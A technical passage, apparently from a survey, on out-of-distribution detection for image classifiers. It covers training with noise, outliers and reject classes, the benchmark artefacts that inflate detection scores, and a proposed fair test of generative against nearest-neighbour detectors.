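The penalty is lowest when the classifier gives every class equal probability. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the rest are random pixels. Hein and colleagues blur all of them and then stretch their contrast, which makes them smoother and a little more like photographs. They set λ to 1, so each batch contains as many noise images as training images.

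This lowers confidence on the noise itself, but a search can still find similar noise on which confidence is high. The stronger method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), runs such a search during training. It changes each pixel by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) over 40 steps to raise the network's confidence, then penalises the confidence on the result. The table gives mean confidence, and its "adversarial noise" rows come from a 200-step search.

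| Training set and input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: own test digits | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST: clothing | 65% | 37% | 24% |
| MNIST: handwritten letters | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| MNIST: adversarial noise | 100% | 10% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10: own test photographs | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10: SVHN house numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% | 76% | 76% |
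| CIFAR-10: adversarial noise | 100% | 99% | 11% |

Accuracy barely changed, and ACET reduced the CIFAR-10 error rate from 8.87% to 8.44%. But both methods help least with inputs most like the training data. ACET lowered confidence on letters by only seven points and left confidence on new kinds of animals and objects unchanged. Noise contains no examples of what distinguishes a fox from a dog, so penalizing confidence on noise does little to train the network to respond to such differences.

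After ACET training, a network's confidence still grows as an input is scaled up, as the ReLU theorem predicts. To reach 99.9% confidence from the CIFAR-10 network, a noise image typically had to be multiplied by 45.3, up from 8.1 after ordinary training. For CIFAR-100, the factor stayed at 9.9. When Hein and colleagues moved the pixel values back into the permitted range, 3.4% of the scaled images still got more than 95% confidence from the CIFAR-10 network, and 50.2% did from the SVHN network. After ordinary training, 99.9% of the images did so for both networks.

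Tang and colleagues later tried both methods with a ResNet-18 and found much smaller benefits. Confidence on house numbers fell from 84% to 72% with CEDA and 82% with ACET. The error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with CEDA and 6.9% with ACET. The results of training on noise therefore seem to depend a good deal on the network and training details.

### Training on other photographs

Outlier exposure replaces the noise with real images from other sources and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using TIN-597, a collection of photographs in 597 other classes, as outliers. This improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets they tried, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs.

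Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of familiar classes that came from other collections or had damage such as blur, fog or noise. Li and colleagues argue that training a network to be unsure about a wide range of images makes it worse at recognising familiar objects in new conditions. A developer may prefer a network that recognises a cat in fog to one that flags the picture as unfamiliar.

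Rashid and colleagues measured calibration instead of accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. As the damage got worse, confidence strayed furthest from accuracy in the ordinary network and stayed closest to it in networks trained with outlier exposure. So even if outlier exposure causes more mistakes on damaged photographs, it may give users a better indication of which answers to distrust.

### A class for everything else

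Another option is to give the classifier an extra output for "none of these" and train it on outlier images. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this can work better than training the classifier to give outliers equal probabilities for every class. A ReLU network almost always gives one class a probability near 1 far from the training data, which does no harm if that class is "none of these".

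Vernekar and colleagues compared two ways of training a classifier with outliers. Their data were two round clusters of points, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), with outliers placed just outside the clusters. A network trained to give the outliers equal class probabilities was still highly confident about many points farther away. A network with a reject class put those distant points in that class. Both networks worked when the training outliers covered the whole test area. Vernekar and colleagues say they can't guarantee that training will produce the desired result. They also tried to generate the outliers with a GAN, but its samples covered only part of the boundary around the clusters, even in two dimensions.

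Images can be unfamiliar in far more ways than points in a plane. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They consider a reject class the most natural way to correct the classifier's task, but only if a developer can collect outliers that represent what the system will encounter. They give autonomous driving as a case where unfamiliar inputs differ every time.

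Rashid and colleagues changed the design of the extra output so that it wins far from the data whatever the outliers are. Their method, PreLoad, computes the ordinary logits from the features *z* as usual but computes the extra logit from the squared features:

$$\text{logit}_{K+1}=w\cdot z^2+b,\qquad\text{with every weight in } w \text{ positive}$$

A logit that grows with the square of a feature eventually exceeds any logit that grows linearly. Suppose there is one feature *z*, the highest ordinary logit is 2*z*, and the extra logit is 0.01*z*². At *z* = 10, the ordinary logit is 20 and the extra logit is 1. The two are equal at *z* = 200, and at *z* = 1,000 the ordinary logit is 2,000 and the extra logit is 10,000. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can approach 100% confidence as an input grows without limit, and that in ReLU networks the extra class ends up with the highest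 logit in almost every direction.

PreLoad, outlier exposure and an ordinary reject class all used 300,000 outlier images in training. The comparison also includes a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the features of an ordinary network. The table gives FPR@95. The distant-noise column uses random images multiplied by 10,000, and the other columns average results over six unfamiliar datasets, two of which are also noise.

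| Method | CIFAR-10, distant noise | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100% | 10.9% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 0% | 47.7% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 5.5% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary reject class | 20% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The ordinary reject class's 20% on distant noise is an average of five runs, and the reported error suggests that it failed completely in one and worked perfectly in the other four. PreLoad rejects this noise reliably, but on the realistic collections it performs about as well as the ordinary reject class, so its advantage over the ordinary classifier there comes from the outlier images rather than from squaring. The Gaussian mixture also rejects all the distant noise, and it uses no outliers, but it is much weaker on realistic images.

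Some newer networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations at every layer. Rashid and colleagues note that this keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. The bound can still be high enough to allow 99.9% confidence on an unfamiliar image.

### Synthetic images between the classes

Noise is too unlike the training data to teach a network about similar classes, and suitable outlier photographs may not exist. Tang and colleagues therefore make their own outliers, which they place between the training images:

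1. An autoencoder compresses each training image to a short vector.
2. A technique called optimal transport divides a simple space of random points into cells of equal probability, one for each training image.
3. The method finds neighbouring cells whose image vectors point in very different directions, and keeps the 10% of boundaries with the largest angles.
4. It mixes the two vectors on either side of such a boundary and decodes the mixture into an image, which typically has features of both originals.
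5. The classifier trains on equal numbers of real images and mixtures, and learns to give every class the same probability on the mixtures.

The classifier needs no density model at test time, but the decoder is a generator, so the method still involves some generative modelling. As in ND-GAN, the generator helps by producing images that belong to no class.

This reduced confidence on similar classes more than noise did. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 84% to 13% on house numbers and from 86% to 65% on CIFAR-100 photographs. For a LeNet trained on MNIST, it fell from 82% to 50% on handwritten letters. The error rate rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.67% to 1.0% on MNIST, although Tang and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved.

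Lower confidence also didn't guarantee good detection. The new CIFAR-10 network had an FPR@95 of 1.2% on house numbers but 63% on CIFAR-100 photographs. Pasarkar and Dieng measured 53% on CIFAR-100 using softmax confidence from ordinary ResNet-18 networks, but the networks were trained differently, so the comparison is inexact.

On ImageNet, the method changed detection only slightly. FPR@95 fell from 52.8% to 49.2% on iNaturalist and rose from 66.1% to 66.5% on Textures. On ImageNet's own test photographs, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.6% while average confidence rose from 80% to 89%, which implies that the network was overconfident on familiar images by about 15 percentage points. Tang and colleagues also report a calibration error of only 0.027, but the two results can't describe the same predictions, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and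 accuracy.

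## What do tests that mix in another dataset measure?

Most experiments on novelty detection take the familiar images from one dataset and the novel images from another. The two datasets differ in their classes and also in how the images were collected, cropped, resized and stored. A detector can respond to any of these differences, and a high AUROC doesn't show which it used.

### Cues other than the class

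| Novel images | Familiar images | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot characters | MNIST digits | Stroke width, size and position of the drawing |
| notMNIST letters | MNIST digits | Solid printed shapes, more white area |
| EMNIST letters | MNIST digits | Very little |
| Colour photographs | MNIST digits | Background, shades of grey, texture |
| Noise | Any pictures | No smooth areas or outlines |
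| Classes held out of the same dataset | The remaining classes | Typical backgrounds and colours of each class |

Omniglot drawings are 105 pixels wide and MNIST images are 28. Shrinking a drawing to 28 pixels narrows a three-pixel stroke to a thin grey line 0.8 pixels wide. Strokes in MNIST are usually two or three pixels wide, so unless the experimenter thickens the Omniglot strokes, a detector could reject many characters for their thin lines alone. It would presumably also reject a digit drawn with lines that thin. EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in the MNIST format, gives a stricter test because its letters went through nearly the same processing as the MNIST digits.

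Benchmarks can grade difficulty by background style rather than by class. *OpenOOD* counts notMNIST letters and FashionMNIST clothing as "near" to MNIST because they share its background style, and counts photographs as "far".

Holding out classes from a single dataset removes most of these cues, but not all. A detector that has never seen ships might still flag them because of the blue water. Roady and colleagues compared this design with two easier ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and tested it on noise, on scene photographs from another dataset (Places), and on the other 500 ImageNet classes. They removed classes that appear in both datasets and tuned the detectors only on noise. The table gives the AUROCs.

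| Score | Noise | Places | Held-out ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.976 | 0.823 | 0.785 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.985 | 0.828 | 0.696 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.886 | 0.592 | 0.689 |
| Softmax confidence after training on background images | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.795 |

The first two scores did best on noise and worst on held-out classes. The Mahalanobis distance did worst on Places, so inputs from another dataset aren't always easier to detect than held-out classes from the same dataset.

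The last row comes from a network that also trained on background images, much as in outlier exposure. This raised the AUROC by 0.087 on Places but by only 0.010 on held-out ImageNet classes. The background images came from Places, so the network may mostly have learned to recognise that dataset. The reverse experiment fits this explanation. When Roady and colleagues trained a network on Places with ImageNet photographs as the background, its AUROC rose from 0.604 to 0.860 on ImageNet photographs, and from 0.589 to 0.600 on held-out types of scene.

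### The resizing result

Heng and colleagues found that enlarging images leaves a blur, a cue unrelated to what the pictures show. Their diffusion model takes 64 by 64 pixel images, so an experimenter has to enlarge CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 by 32, and shrink CelebA faces, which are larger. Enlarging an image blurs it by filling the gaps between pixels with averages. For example, a row of pixels with the values 0, 100 and 0 becomes 0, 50, 100, 50 and 0, so the largest step between neighbours falls from 100 to 50.

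The detector separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when Heng and colleagues resized each dataset directly to 64 by 64 pixels. They then shrank the CelebA faces to 32 by 32 before enlarging both datasets to 64 by 64, so that both had the same blur. The AUROC fell to 0.502, which is no better than guessing. For CIFAR-10 against Textures, it fell from 0.999 to 0.841, so the detector was also using differences other than blur.

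The method used to shrink the faces also affects the result. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) tested Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 with faces shrunk in three ways. Likelihood had an AUROC of about 0.53 with bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, and 0.75 with the sharper Lanczos method. It reached about 0.94 with nearest-pixel sampling, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. This sampling leaves the faces rougher, and density models usually give rougher images lower likelihood.

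This could explain why the density-of-states score detected faces under a CIFAR-10 model much better in the original test by Morningstar and colleagues than in the repeat by Bomatter and colleagues. In the interpolation experiment, the same score ranged from 0.59 to 0.94 for one Glow model, depending only on how the experimenters shrank the faces.

### When a detector learns to recognise the dataset

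Some detectors use OOD examples to choose their settings or to learn a direction in feature space. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the resulting improvement carries over to a new source of images. They paired 11 networks trained on ImageNet with five OOD datasets, and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100 with six OOD datasets.

They split each OOD dataset in half and fitted each detector in two ways. Under the usual protocol, they fitted the detector on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. Under the stricter one, they fitted it on all the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same images. Both protocols used the same familiar images, so the only difference was whether the detector had seen examples from the test dataset.

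The table gives AUROCs in points, where 100 is perfect. The unfitted score, which Lee and Kang call VarRatio, compares an image's distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of its distances to all the class means.

| What the detector fits on OOD data | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
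| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features seemed to beat the unfitted score by 9.78 points, but the gain fell to 2.52 points on a new dataset. About three quarters of the apparent gain therefore came from recognising the dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fit seemed to gain 13.67 points, but on a new dataset it was 6.14 points worse than the unfitted score.

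The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. FPR@95 for the linear fit rose from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100. A developer relying on the usual protocol would expect the ImageNet detector to accept one unfamiliar image in twenty, but it would accept more than one in three.

Testing on new images from the same dataset doesn't reveal this problem, because it checks only whether the detector has memorised individual images. The number of fitted parameters doesn't explain the problem either. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as inputs but increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, AUROC rose by 1.3 points on the same dataset and fell by 0.3 points on a held-out dataset.

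Information about which training classes an image resembled mattered more. Suppose close-ups of textures tend to lie near the class "honeycomb". If a detector can identify which distance belongs to that class, it can learn to reject images near it, which helps with textures but not with plants. Lee and Kang removed this information by sorting each image's distances from smallest to largest. The gap between the two protocols fell from 8.33 to 3.11 points on ImageNet and from 16.83 to 6.83 on CIFAR-100, although the detectors still received the same distances.

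They also derived a formula for the gap. Let Δ be the shift from the average familiar feature vector to the average vector of the OOD dataset in the test, after rescaling the features so that they vary equally in every direction. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the corresponding shift for the other OOD datasets. The loss of separation, in standard deviations, is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

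Suppose two features each have variance 1. The test dataset shifts both by 2, and the other datasets shift only the first by 2. A detector fitted on the test dataset uses both features and separates the averages by 2.83 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 97.7. A detector fitted on the other datasets uses only the first feature and separates the averages by 2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 92.1. Across the ImageNet networks and types of input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

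### Why one constant did not cause the problem

Benchmarks often have a designated validation dataset for choosing a detector's settings. When Lee and Kang chose a single constant this way, the scores were 89.40 on ImageNet and 80.74 on CIFAR-100 under the usual protocol, and 89.41 and 80.73 under the stricter one.

The constant sets only how much weight the detector gives to the variance of the class distances relative to the nearest distance. Changing it can't tune the detector to honeycombs or any other feature of one dataset. But this lack of flexibility isn't the whole explanation, because there was a gap (0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100) when Lee and Kang chose the same constant separately for each test dataset.

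The dataset used to choose the constant also mattered. For ImageNet, the validation dataset is one of the five test datasets, so the constant came from a different dataset in the other four tests. The same is true of five of the six CIFAR-100 tests. Both protocols therefore chose the constant on a dataset other than the one being tested in most cases, and there was little reason to expect them to differ. There was also little improvement to lose, since the constant gained only 0.27 points over the unfitted score on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-100.

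Lee and Kang tested linear fits and one type of neural network, so other fitting methods might behave differently. Fitting on more OOD datasets also narrowed the gap. For the unsorted class distances on ImageNet, it fell from 13.65 points with one dataset to 8.33 with four, and it was still falling.

A density model or nearest-neighbour detector that uses only familiar images can't learn to recognise an OOD dataset in this way, but it can still respond to blur or stroke width.

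### New classes or new conditions?

For a network trained on photographs of dogs, a sketch of a dog is a covariate shift, and a photograph of a different animal is a semantic shift. Most outside datasets combine the two. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate them by selecting 31,807 photographs of 637 new classes from the larger catalogue that also supplied the standard ImageNet classes.

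Of nine detection scores tested on 13 networks, the best improved on softmax confidence by 5.5 AUROC points when the novel images came from another collection, OpenImage-O. When they came from ImageNet-OOD, no score improved on it by as much as one point. Much of the apparent progress beyond softmax confidence therefore seems to depend on differences between collections.

Yang and colleagues also mixed sketches of classes the classifier was trained on with photographs of new classes. A detector of new classes should rate the photographs as more novel, but all nine scores had AUROCs below 0.5. Nearest-neighbour distance had the lowest, 0.263, which means it rated the sketch as more novel in about 74% of sketch-photograph pairs. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.464.

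Detectors responded to image quality even when applied to networks with random weights, which have learned no classes. They consistently rated blurred photographs as more novel than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as less novel. They detected the new classes in ImageNet-OOD at near chance, as expected from untrained networks.

Generative detectors don't respond equally to every change in conditions. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) measured how well a diffusion model restored damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. At one setting, the AUROC for detecting damage averaged 0.632, but it was 0.501 for artificial snow. Whether the snow result is a failure depends on the application. A medical system might need to reject poor scans, while a wildlife camera should still recognise a fox in the snow.

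*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added a "full-spectrum" test for users like the owner of the wildlife camera. The test counts familiar objects in unusual conditions as familiar, so a detector loses points for rejecting them. Zhang and colleagues found that every current method had significant difficulty with it.

The same benchmark divides novel images into near and far. For CIFAR-10, it divides them by content, with photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, and labeled the harder ones near. So detectors do worse on ImageNet's near datasets as a result of how the benchmark defines them.

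### Familiar objects among the novel images

A test also gives misleading results if the supposedly novel images contain familiar objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet and found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-Hard and 25.6% from Textures. The rates were much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of iNaturalist plants (2.5%).

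Some classes overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases an ImageNet object appears incidentally, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a success.

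If 41.6% of the supposedly novel images are contaminated, a detector that rejects every truly novel image and treats contaminated images like any other familiar ones would have an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5, or 0.79, and an FPR@95 of about 40%. The best result on SSB-Hard in the comparison by Pasarkar and Dieng was 0.752, which may be closer to the practical limit than it looks. The 0.79 limit is approximate because a detector may find a half-hidden familiar object somewhat unusual, and OpenOOD uses a version of SSB-Hard with slightly fewer classes.

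Contamination can also change how detectors compare. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR@95 for one vision transformer fell by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 points with softmax confidence.

The replacement dataset, NINCO, contains 5,879 manually checked images in 64 classes. It excludes anything that could fit an ImageNet label under a loose reading. For example, ImageNet's "orangutan" class refers to the Bornean species, but NINCO excludes Sumatran orangutans too. The NINCO paper also introduces synthetic test images, such as those a faulty camera might produce, and many detectors that worked well on natural photographs missed them.

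Yang and colleagues made similar choices when they built ImageNet-OOD. They removed broader and narrower versions of the ImageNet classes, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can distinguish by eye, which ruled out violas because they look like violins. They also removed every living thing, because the catalogue classifies organisms inconsistently. ImageNet-OOD is therefore a clean test of new objects, but it can't show whether a detector would flag a new species.

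Removing ambiguous images makes a test more valid and usually easier. Wang and colleagues removed Omniglot characters that look like digits, so the published error rate may not apply when a user's inputs include such characters.

### Which measure answers the user's question?

A detector used to find new classes to add to a system should flag novel images but not familiar ones that the classifier got wrong, while a detector used to avoid wrong answers should flag both. Yang and colleagues scored the same detectors for both purposes. The largest logit did better than softmax confidence at finding new classes (80.5 versus 79.8 AUROC) but worse at finding all wrong answers (84.1 versus 86.9). It was no better than softmax confidence at giving novel images low scores, but it gave misclassified familiar images higher scores, which helps with the first purpose and hurts with the second.

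AUROC is useful when searching for new classes if nobody knows how common they will be. But it averages over all thresholds, so two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use, and a user who has to pick a threshold needs FPR@95. Suppose one detector separates 90% of novel images perfectly and can't distinguish the other 10% from familiar ones. Its AUROC is 0.95 and its FPR@95 is 9.5%. A second detector, whose scores for familiar and novel images form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, also has an AUROC of 0.95, but its FPR@95 is 25%.

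A risk-coverage curve suits someone who wants few wrong answers, because its errors include both misclassified familiar images and accepted novel ones. The curve depends on the share of novel inputs, as it did in the mixture of digits and Omniglot characters, so the test has to use a realistic share or report results for several.

A single score isn't enough to judge a detector if tests differ in difficulty. Burlina, Joshi and Wang (2019), in *Where's Wally Now?*, propose plotting AUROC against the complexity of the problem, so that a detector can't look good merely because its developers chose easy data.

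### A fair test of a generator against nearest neighbours

The experiment by Wang and colleagues left open whether rejecting Omniglot characters requires a generator. The following test could settle that.

1. Use three sources of novel images for a digit classifier: digits left out of training, EMNIST letters and Omniglot characters. Repeat the test on CIFAR-100 with some classes held out, because several simple methods already do very well on digits.
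2. Give all the characters the same stroke width, size, position and contrast. Ask some people to draw ordinary digits with the same tool that produced the Omniglot characters, and count these as familiar. A detector that rejects them is responding to how people made the drawings.
3. Have two people remove letters that could pass for digits before anyone runs a detector.
4. Let one classifier supply all the labels. Give the generator and the nearest-neighbour search the same training images, and compare them first on pixels and then on the same features.
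5. Include softmax confidence, the amount of ink and the compressed file size as baselines. If ink alone separates two collections, that pair can't show what a generator adds.
6. Try the same number of settings for each detector. Choose them on familiar images, or on a novel dataset that plays no part in the final test.
7. Set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images that neither detector has used.
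8. Train each generator several times. In the 2022 interpolation paper, two saved versions of one Glow model fitted CIFAR-10 equally well, but one of the scores detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.794 for one version and 0.689 for the other.
9. For each novel source, report AUROC and the share of images accepted. Then plot risk against coverage with novel images as 1%, 10% and 50% of the inputs.

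Results on the held-out digits and CIFAR-100 classes should count most, because these inputs offer the fewest other cues. If the generator consistently accepts fewer of them than the nearest-neighbour search does across repeated training runs, it adds something that stored examples don't provide. If it does better only on Omniglot, and also rejects digits drawn with the Omniglot tool, its advantage probably comes from the drawing style.

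If the generator is a GAN, the experimenter should also repeat its search from many more starting points, in case the GAN's advantage comes only from searches that stopped early.
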